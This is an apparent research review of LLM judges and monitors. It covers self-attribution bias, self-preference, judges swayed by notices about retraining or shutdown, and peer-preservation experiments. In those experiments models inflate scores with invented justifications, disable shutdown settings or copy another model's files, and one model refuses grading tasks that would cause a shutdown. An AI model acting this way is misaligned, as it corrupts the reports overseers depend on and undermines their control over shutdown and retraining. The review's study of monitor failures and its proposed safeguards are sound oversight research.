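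Opus 4.8 also ranked the sessions best, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference, although it tends to give low scores. This matters little if a team uses it to pick out the 50 worst sessions, but a team that reviews only sessions scoring 8 or more could miss serious ones. That team would need to lower the threshold or average the scores with those of a model from another developer. Apollo Research found that such averages worked better than repeated scores from a single model, because repeating the scoring doesn't remove the model's bias.

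### An effect of the role or of long records

None of these studies tested a model on the same records when it wasn't acting as an overseer, so they can't show whether the role causes the errors. The role might cause them if a model that has to deliver a verdict treats the agent's claims as facts and checks only whether they would mean the task succeeded. But a model might be just as trusting whenever it reads a long record that includes a summary, for instance when it takes over a half-finished project from another agent.

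The evidence somewhat favours the second explanation. On OSWorld, an older set of desktop tasks, Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that monitors wrongly accepted 20% of failed runs of up to 16 steps and 37% of longer ones. A long run is harder for any reader to check, especially from five screenshots. People were also unsure about many of the hard *OSReward* runs, even though they could see every screenshot. Shapira and colleagues' tests of models in conversation showed that trust in apparently well-supported claims is not limited to monitors.

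Anchoring on an agent's claims, whatever causes it, explains only part of why monitors accept too much failed work. Andrade and colleagues' monitors accepted many failed runs without reading the agents' prose, and removing the prose barely helped Advani's monitors. *Gaming the Judge* shows that an agent's reasoning can sway a monitor, but it doesn't show that the same model would be swayed less in another role.

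An experimenter could separate the two explanations by taking successful and failed runs and preparing two versions of each, one with the agent's claim to have finished and one without it. In one prompt, the experimenter would ask a model, as a monitor, whether the task is complete. In another, the experimenter would ask the same model to take over the work and answer the same question before continuing. The runs should come from a different model, in case monitors treat their own actions differently.

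If the claim increased acceptance of failed runs more when the model was a monitor than when it was a successor, the monitor's role would be adding to the anchoring. An equal increase would suggest a weakness shared by both roles. Repeating the test with short and long runs would show whether the claim's effect grows with length in both roles, as the second explanation predicts. Including successful runs would let researchers calculate d′ and c.

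## Monitors that review their own actions

Coding agents often review their own work. Once an agent has written a patch (a set of changes to a program), a developer can ask it in the same conversation whether the patch is safe to merge. This is simple to set up and takes fairly little compute, because the model can reuse its earlier computation on the conversation. But it makes one model both the actor and the overseer, whereas the monitors described so far read an agent's record from outside the agent's conversation.

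*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, rated the correctness or risk of actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as something the model had written earlier, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single reply.

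Some of the actions were patches for real software, which came with tests of whether each patch worked. For another set of patches, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to do something insecure, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. Other actions took place on simulated computers, where models handled phishing emails or had the chance to leak confidential documents.

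The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. Khullar and colleagues call this *self-attribution bias*. All ten models showed it, though some showed it only in certain settings.

### How the ratings change

For the software patches, Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections), which is the chance that a monitor rates a random working patch above a random broken one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. When the patches appeared as its own, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs wrongly, respectively.

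If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, these figures mean that discriminability (d′) fell from 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. The bias raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones, so a stricter threshold could not fully correct for it. In this respect, the bias is worse than the leniency that Cai and colleagues found in judges reading explanations.

In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure code patch when the patch appeared as the monitor's own. The set included no safe patches, so the result doesn't show whether approval of those rose too.

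Some individual ratings reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports a smaller average shift. After the experimenters made models click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

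The computer-use results need some caution. The baseline question was about an action someone might take, while the questions in the other formats were about one the model had supposedly already taken, so the formats differed in more than the action's apparent author. The researchers also left out cases where a model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one, which may have removed some of the most critical reactions.

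Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

### Stated and implied authorship

A prompt can state who wrote a patch ("you wrote this"), or it can imply that the model did by placing the patch in the model's own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues compared the two using insecure patches. In fresh conversations, they told the monitor that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across these versions, on a ten-point scale. The ratings dropped much further when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

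Other recent work suggests that naming an author can have a small effect on a model's ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, the judges could not favour their own prose. The average score was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when a selection was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whoever had made it. All ten judges showed this increase.

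The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Chae and colleagues also asked for judgments of taste, which a label can probably affect more than it can affect judgments about a security flaw. Removing the words "you wrote this" may help slightly, but it won't eliminate the larger effect of position in the conversation.

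### Why tests on fixed examples look too good

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of actions produced by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues call such tests *off-policy*, and tests on the monitor's own output *on-policy*. In some off-policy tests, they inserted another author's work into the conversation as though the monitor had written it. The bias was usually weak or absent. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats.

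The gap between this 0.99 and the 0.89 and 0.92 for GPT-5's ratings of the same patches may not be due to authorship, because the rater changes too. Sonnet 4 might simply be a steadier reviewer than GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5 with itself in a fresh conversation avoids this problem, as does a larger test in which the models rated each other's patches. In that test, a given monitor's ratings rose most between the fresh and previous-turn formats when it had written the patches itself.

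A model's leniency also depends on more than recognising its own code. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment, asked whether monitors go easier on themselves than on others. In reply, the online post on *Self-Attribution Bias* cites ratings from fresh conversations, where models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. The bias in the coding tests therefore seems to require both text that the model really produced and a conversation that presents it as the model's own.

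Fixed examples lack the first of these, so they make a self-reviewing monitor look better than it will be in use. Suppose a team tests a monitor on another model's patches, finds that it scores broken ones about 3, and decides to block anything below 5. If the monitor scores its own broken patches about 6, they will get through. To notice this, the team would have to test the monitor on its own freshly generated output, in the format it will use.

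The rule has exceptions in both directions. The phishing scenarios were all fixed examples but still produced sizeable shifts. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own. Mean shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

It is also unclear how far to trust the near-perfect baseline AUROC of 0.99. Wu noticed that almost all the other models rated GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, whereas monitors that accurate should give higher ratings to the model whose patches work more often. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size could be quite different on other code.

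Models' reports on themselves can also mislead a developer who uses them to compare models. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), twelve models reported how often they had inferred more about a user than the evidence supported. Their ranking by these reported rates was roughly the reverse of an outside judge's, with a correlation of −0.60, though this figure is very uncertain with only twelve models. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, but had the highest according to the judge, 48.7%. The rankings probably differ because some models label their own inferences more strictly than others do.

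### Preferring one's own answers

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers when choosing among several. Khullar and colleagues keep the action the same and change only where it appears, so a preference for the model's own style would affect both placements equally.

Self-preference can also be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is not. Even the harmful kind may have little to do with who wrote the answer, because a judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.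 On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of being the better one, but only 6.5 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, 51% of the examples of self-preference remained statistically significant with this control.

Newer models still show some self-preference. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so they were probably responding to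 something in the answers themselves.

But the same judges' scores were less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so a judge that ranks its own work higher is not necessarily wrong. A model's answers presumably reflect some standard of quality, and the model may apply the same standard when it judges.

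Familiarity could explain part of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open models and found that each gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable outputs.

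Not every judge clearly favours its own model family. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 3,000 messages that models from the same three families had written in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. On a scale from 0 to 5, the Gemini judge scored its own family's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. The GPT and Claude judges each scored their own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

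This measure does not correct for a judge's general leniency. Across all the messages, Gemini scored about 0.7 points higher on average than the other two judges, so much of its premium may be leniency. Claude scored about 0.6 points lower than the other two, so it was much less severe with its own family than with the rest. This may reflect a hidden preference, or Claude's messages may have had fewer faults to penalise. Rankings and pairwise choices avoid the leniency problem because even a lenient judge has to put one answer first.

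### Failing to correct one's own errors

Self-attribution bias is closely related to models' failure to correct errors in their own replies. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. The 14 open models without built-in reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the error was in their own reply. With that reduction, a model that recovered from 80% of a user's errors would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the reduction was 41.4%.

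Tsui did not instruct the models to check anything, so perhaps many of them never started checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89.3%. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked their monitors for a rating, and the monitors were still too generous. The two effects may share a cause, but prompting a model to look again does not guarantee that it will judge correctly.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models for a check. They took a wrong claim from an agent's reasoning and presented it again, word for word, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Models openly rejected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. In the baseline, however, the claim appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so some of the increase probably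 comes from singling the claim out. In a follow-up with one model, they attributed part of the increase to marking off the claim and part to the role label.

The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the change made them report more errors but did not make their final answers more accurate. An agent that corrects an error without reporting it may still finish its task, but a monitor that does this has failed because its job is to report the error.

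*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no such problem. It used 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write only in capitals, and offered models a correction that a program had confirmed. Models that had written the draft in the same conversation rejected 15.3% of the corrections and models that saw it afresh rejected 20.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fresh model always came from a different family, so again both the rater and the framing changed. Models that had written the draft rejected about 15% whatever their family, but the fresh models' rates ran from 9% to 44%, so the comparison reflects how strict the fresh models were more than any effect of reviewing one's own work. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every kind of self-review suffers. A model has less room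 to be generous when it judges a specific correction to a visible fault than when it scores a patch out of ten.

### Separating the actor from the overseer

Self-attribution bias comes from combining the actor and the overseer in one context. It is not strictly a role effect, because the model acts as an overseer in both the fresh and the self-attributing formats. It also differs from stubbornness under pressure, since models in conversation often abandon their earlier answers too easily. Khullar and colleagues saw no sign that it was a deliberate effort to protect other models.

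The suggested remedy is to move the action, with the record a monitor needs, into a new context. This restored the AUROC to 0.99 for GPT-5's patches. It uses more compute because the monitor has to process the record again, but it doesn't require a different model.

A direct test of fresh contexts gave a weaker result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The bias tends to be weak for text the model did not write, such as these planted errors, so the experiment may well understate the benefit of a fresh session. The sessions also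 differed in language, with the fresh reviews in English and the others in Korean.

A fresh context can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but attributed the errors to a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A reviewer's ability therefore matters too, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. In a separate call, the models reviewed the solutions and rewrote them if necessary, without running the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

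| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

A model can review its own work usefully in a separate call. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failed programs this way and broke 6 that had worked, though Opus 4.7 fixed 3 of its own and broke 3. Using a different model as the reviewer did not guarantee improvement, since GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Opus 4.7's working programs and fixed only 3. None of these reviewers could run the code. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, and for a coding agent the most obvious source is a test run.

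## Judges that know what their verdict will lead to

An overseer's verdict can decide what happens to another system. A low score may lead a developer to retrain or withdraw a model, and a high score may lead to its release. A teacher who knows that one more failing mark will get a pupil expelled might mark the next essay more kindly, and a language model that knows what its verdict will lead to could be lenient in a similar way. This pressure comes with the overseer's role, because a model that only answers questions doesn't decide what happens to another system.

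The effect of information about a verdict's consequences is also separate from a judge's leniency towards its own work or towards an agent's claim of success. The text under review stays the same, and only that information changes. It might come from a prompt that explains why the task matters, or from a company policy that the judge reads while grading.

### A notice about what the scores decide

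Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges change their verdicts when they know what those verdicts will lead to. They collected 1,520 responses to requests from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test how models handle harmful requests, and from MT-Bench, which contains ordinary questions. The responses were divided equally into four groups: safe and helpful, borderline, refusals, and openly harmful. For a request about household chemicals, for example, the safe response warned readers never to store bleach and ammonia together, while the borderline one explained how the two react and left out the safety advice.

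Three open models judged every response "safe" or "unsafe" under four versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a task), for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline version described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. Each of the other three added a different notice, saying either that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently shut down, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

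The table shows the share of borderline responses that each judge called unsafe. R1-32B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small model that reasons before it answers.

| Judge | Requests from | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
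| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Gupta and colleagues highlight R1-32B's drop from 33.1% to 23.3% on HarmBench, a relative fall of 30%. This happened under the deployment notice. They had expected that notice to make the judges stricter, since a harmful model does more damage when millions of people use it. They had also expected the threat of shutdown to have a larger effect than the threat of retraining, but it did not.

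On HarmBench, the notices made the judges more lenient without clearly affecting how well they told borderline responses from safe ones. If the borderline responses count as wrong and the safe ones as right, the judges' average discriminability (d′) was 0.89 without a notice and 0.86 with one. The criterion (c) fell from −0.78 to −0.93. This drop is well under half the one Cai and colleagues found when they gave judges an explanation to read, though they used different models and a different task.

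It is also unclear how many of the lost "unsafe" verdicts were correct. Gupta and colleagues designed the borderline responses to be ambiguous, and even without a notice the judges called most of those from HarmBench and WildGuard safe. The openly harmful responses are a better test of serious errors. On HarmBench, the deployment notice lowered Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate for these responses from 96.0% to 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3's from 86.7% to 81.3%, while R1-32B's barely changed.

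### How much of the shift could be chance

Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons between a notice and the baseline, one for each combination of judge, notice, kind of response and harmful-request set. They count 58 as lenient and report a probability below one in a thousand of getting that many by chance. But their count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. Their detailed results show that the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so the count should be 56 even with the unchanged comparisons included.

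Without the unchanged cases, 46 of the remaining 62 comparisons show leniency. That would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because all three notices are compared with the same baseline. A judge that happened to be slightly strict in its baseline run would look lenient in all three comparisons.

DeepSeek-V3 called one of the 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe in the baseline and none under any of the three notices, so a single verdict produced three lenient comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B called no refusals unsafe in the baseline for either harmful-request set, so it could not become more lenient, yet its six unchanged results count towards the total.

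A fairer count averages the results across the three notices for each judge, kind of response and set. Of the 24 averages, 17 moved towards leniency, 5 moved towards strictness and 2 stayed the same. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, at least 17 of the 22 that changed would move towards leniency about 0.8% of the time. This test still somewhat overstates the evidence because all three judges read the same responses, but it suggests that the notices had some effect.

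Most of that effect is on HarmBench, where 11 of the 12 averages were lenient and none was strict. On WildGuard, 6 were lenient and 5 were strict. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points across the two sets, depending on the notice. The individual results they list give a smaller average fall of 1.6 points overall, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

The MT-Bench results, which are not among the 72 comparisons, went in both directions. Under the deployment notice, DeepSeek-V3 called 61.3% of the borderline answers unsafe, down from 73.8%, a larger shift than the one the researchers highlight. But all three notices made it harsher on refusals, raising the share it called unsafe from 55.0% in the baseline to as much as 66.3%. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the judge may have been using "unsafe" to mean "bad".

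R1-32B's 9.8-point drop needs particular caution. It is the largest of the 72 shifts, and the largest of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the true effect. R1-32B was also the only judge run with random sampling, and the experiment did not repeat the baseline to measure how often its verdicts changed by chance.

A more basic problem is the lack of a neutral notice. Each notice opened with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and a description of the evaluation, such as "a critical safety audit", before mentioning the consequence. Any of that wording could have changed the verdicts, and a notice saying that the scores would be archived would have been a simple check. Prompts can change a judge's leniency a great deal even when its accuracy stays much the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a leniency rate of 81.3% with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a long,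 detailed one. The longer prompt made judges stricter in that study, so length alone probably doesn't explain why verdicts became more lenient on HarmBench.

### Favouring the model or avoiding conflict

Gupta and colleagues call the leniency under the deployment notice a paradox. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict. But the result is a paradox only if the judge weighs the danger to the public. A judge that favoured the model under review would be lenient in all three cases, because a good score saves the model from retraining or shutdown in two of them and leads to its wider use in the third.

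Reversing the consequence would distinguish between these explanations. Given a notice that high scores would lead to shutdown, a judge that favoured the model would lower its scores, while one that just became more agreeable under pressure would still raise them.

The reasoning that R1-32B wrote before its verdicts might also have helped, but Gupta and colleagues only searched it for key phrases. They found none in 4,560 judgments made under a notice, and concluded that the bias is invisible to anyone who inspects the reasoning. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase, and it can't show why a particular verdict changed.

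The complete absence of matches is odd, because the list included ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which should turn up by accident in thousands of passages about drugs, weapons and dangerous chemicals. The results also list only 9 to 13 MT-Bench verdicts per comparison for R1-32B, instead of 80, and none for two kinds of response. The search may therefore have covered less text than the total suggests. Reading the reasoning behind the verdicts that changed would be more informative than this search.

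All three judges are also older models. Newer ones could be less suggestible, or they could infer more from a hint about what their scores are for.

### Graders whose honest score would shut down another model

Newer models have faced a stronger version of this pressure. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act to protect another model from being shut down, which they call *peer-preservation*. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In some tests, a model had the chance to disable a shutdown setting or copy another model's files. In the tests most relevant to judging, it had the chance to inflate a score.

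The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the tasks in full. In one, the model works as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain and marks another agent's 20 answers to questions about mathematics, science and general facts. Company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80%, and accurate marking would put the other agent below that threshold. In another task, the model writes a report on a year of financial results and grades the other agent A, B or C. The results warrant a C, which triggers a shutdown.

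Nobody asks the model to protect the other agent, but its system prompt includes an instruction to read its memory file, which summarises 47 rounds of trust games between the two. The file gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 in the cooperative version, 5.2 in the mixed version and 2.1 in the uncooperative version. By default, the agents' names also differ only by number, as in Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2.

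To measure inflation, the researchers count how often the model gives a score above the shutdown threshold, and subtract how often it does so when the documents mention no shutdown policy. If a model passed the other agent in 30% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, inflation would be 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes ordinary marking errors but doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shutdown threat, because a pass mark by itself could lead a grader to round up a near miss. Keeping the 80% mark but attaching a trivial consequence to it would test for this.

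Some versions of the task also give stronger evidence than others. To pass the agent on the factual questions, a grader has to mark wrong answers as right. In another version, the grader scores the creativity of word associations, and it is harder to tell whether a high score reflects generosity or taste.

Potter and colleagues report that all eight models showed some form of peer-preservation. It was stronger towards agents with a cooperative history, but it also occurred towards uncooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives rates of 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash disabling a shutdown mechanism and "up to 97%" for Gemini 3 Pro copying another model's files. The "up to 99%" in Potter and colleagues' abstract covers all the behaviours. None of these figures, which are the most quoted, measures how often a judge will inflate a score.

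The models' written reasoning is more useful here because it mentions the consequences. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro made up technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. The researchers had told the models that nobody would monitor this reasoning. So Gupta and colleagues' finding that a judge's reasoning shows no sign of the consequences doesn't hold for every judge.

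Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused tasks that would lead to the other agent's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score, because the developer knows there is no verdict and can use another judge.

Some models also graded more honestly when they believed that people were watching. In one version of the task, the company would review the scores, and in the other, nobody would. But in the monitored version, the company also threatened to retrain or replace graders that marked inaccurately. The threat and the reminder to be accurate could also have affected the grading, so the comparison doesn't show that observation alone made the difference.

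In a separate experiment, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* put four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) in charge of shutdown decisions. The models fell into three groups: those that strategically overrode the decision, those that refused on principle and those that fully complied. These results are evidence that peer-preservation exists, but they also show that a model can carry out a shutdown task as instructed.

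### Loyalty, role-play or reluctance to do harm

Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

The memory file makes role-play a serious possibility. Before marking 20 answers, the model reads a detailed history of its friendship with the agent it is marking, even though that history has no bearing on the marks. The model could reasonably conclude that the history is there for a purpose, and write the story that the set-up seems to call for. The fictional company might also encourage role-play.

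Google DeepMind researchers raised a related objection to earlier experiments in which models had schemed to prevent their own shutdown. They found that the scheming almost disappeared without prompt language stressing how important the model's goal was. Song replies that her team's prompts contained no such language. That seems right, although the standard prompt told models to develop a plan and said they needed no permission to complete their tasks, which may have encouraged them to act independently.

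The follow-up paper varies these features one at a time. It uses real company names, replaces the trust games with friendly chats about things like weather and astronomy, or leaves out the prompt's general advice on planning. These variations can test whether the behaviour depends on one detail of the scenario, but they can't by themselves reveal a motive.

Some evidence suggests that models treat other models of their own kind better. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how often five models helped, comforted or protected other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this more often for models of their own family, but Grok 4.3 did it less often. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models give extra weight to a consensus among AI systems. It suggests that models could do this without a motive, because their training text is full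 of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

Judges don't always show favouritism in ordinary scoring, though. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 450 conversations and gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other models. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored the Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points, so the gap probably reflects better answers. If Claude judges are loyal to other Claude models, they may show it only when they know what their verdict will lead to or share a history with the model they are judging.

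Reluctance to do harm explains more of the results. It fits Claude Haiku 4.5's open objections, and it explains why models protected even agents that had treated them badly. Cassel and colleagues similarly suggest that what looks like concern for another model in their own findings may be an aversion to anything that resembles harm. When they asked models to design experiments that might distress other models, they saw some openly object or add safeguards, but they saw no covert sabotage. They note that nobody has yet shown a link between this kind of concern and a monitor colluding with the model it monitors.

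But reluctance to do harm doesn't explain everything. The models protected cooperative agents more than uncooperative ones, although a shutdown would presumably harm both equally. Such reluctance also fits poorly with the results from Gupta and colleagues' deployment notice, in which the worst outcome for the model under review was a missed opportunity. A useful comparison would replace the other agent with a human employee who could lose their job. If graders inflated the employee's scores just as often, loyalty to other AI systems would be very unlikely to be the main cause.

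Knowing who will suffer from a verdict doesn't always sway a language model. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models legal cases that researchers had earlier given to human judges. The models mostly reached similar decisions, but unlike the human judges, they disregarded how sympathetic a party was, which is legally irrelevant. The explicit rules in a legal case may make it easier to ignore irrelevant details. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, didn't define "safe" for their judges, and their notices had the most consistent effect on the borderline responses.

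Softening a verdict to spare whoever it affects may not be specific to overseers either. Li and colleagues found that models in conversation dropped many of their criticisms of a person's conduct when that person was the user. No experiment has yet compared how strongly models do this when they are overseers and when they are not.

### Keeping the consequences out of the judge's view

Whatever the cause, developers can often avoid the problem by separating the marks from the decision. In the OpenBrain task, the judge could mark each of the 20 answers without seeing the shutdown policy, and an ordinary program could calculate the average and compare it with 80%. The judge would then have no threshold to aim for and no history with the agent to consider. Gupta and colleagues also suggest hiding such context from judges.

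Telling a grader to be fair is a weaker safeguard than removing the information that could bias it. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as graders of answers labelled with model names. Both favoured labels from their own company to some degree. A mild request for fairness removed this bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, while a strict one removed it in both. The paper warns that models can still be influenced by information they have been told to ignore.

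Some overseers can't avoid knowing what their verdicts will lead to. In one version of the OpenBrain task, the grader had to run the shutdown command itself if the other agent failed. A monitor with the power to stop an agent is in the same position. The developer could give that power to a separate program, or use a second judge that doesn't know the consequences to score a sample of the same work.

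## Critics that report faults that are not there

The judges and monitors described so far often accept work they should reject, but a critic can also report a fault in sound work. The wording of the request may encourage this. A model asked "Does this function have a bug?" can simply answer no, but "Find the bug in this function" implies that there is one, so a model that finds nothing has to contradict the request. If it tries to comply instead, it may object to a line that works or to a missing feature that nobody asked for.

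### Early critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. Their critic always had to produce a criticism, even of a perfect summary. They therefore also trained the model to judge whether a summary has any flaws and whether a given criticism is valid and helpful. The first judgement can be used to decide whether to ask for a criticism, and the second to filter out bad criticisms.

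The model's criticisms did help people find flaws. When a summary contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the model's suggestions and 27% without them. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when the reviewers had the model's help and 73% when they didn't. Because reviewers could ignore any suggestion, these figures don't show how often the model was wrong.

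Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. The baseline was the average quality of a model's answers. To measure discrimination, they took two answers and kept the one the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure critiquing, they had the model criticise both answers and kept the one whose criticism a person rated less serious. On summaries, discrimination led to better choices than critiquing did, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The researchers concluded that models may detect flaws that they don't mention in their critiques. On addition problems and reading comprehension, critiquing did better.

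This comparison leaves out the harm that invented faults can do, because a person (or a program, on the artificial tasks) treated invalid criticisms as harmless. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured how often critics invent faults. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and rated each review on whether it caught the planted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, but it also invented more bugs and nitpicked more.

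The two results are connected, since a review that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate reviews of each program and picked the one with the highest score, which was a predicted human rating plus a weight multiplied by the number of passages criticised. A higher weight produced longer reviews that caught more real bugs and invented more false ones. The researchers didn't know which balance between the two would be best for training other models. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than any model alone, partly because they deleted some of its comments.

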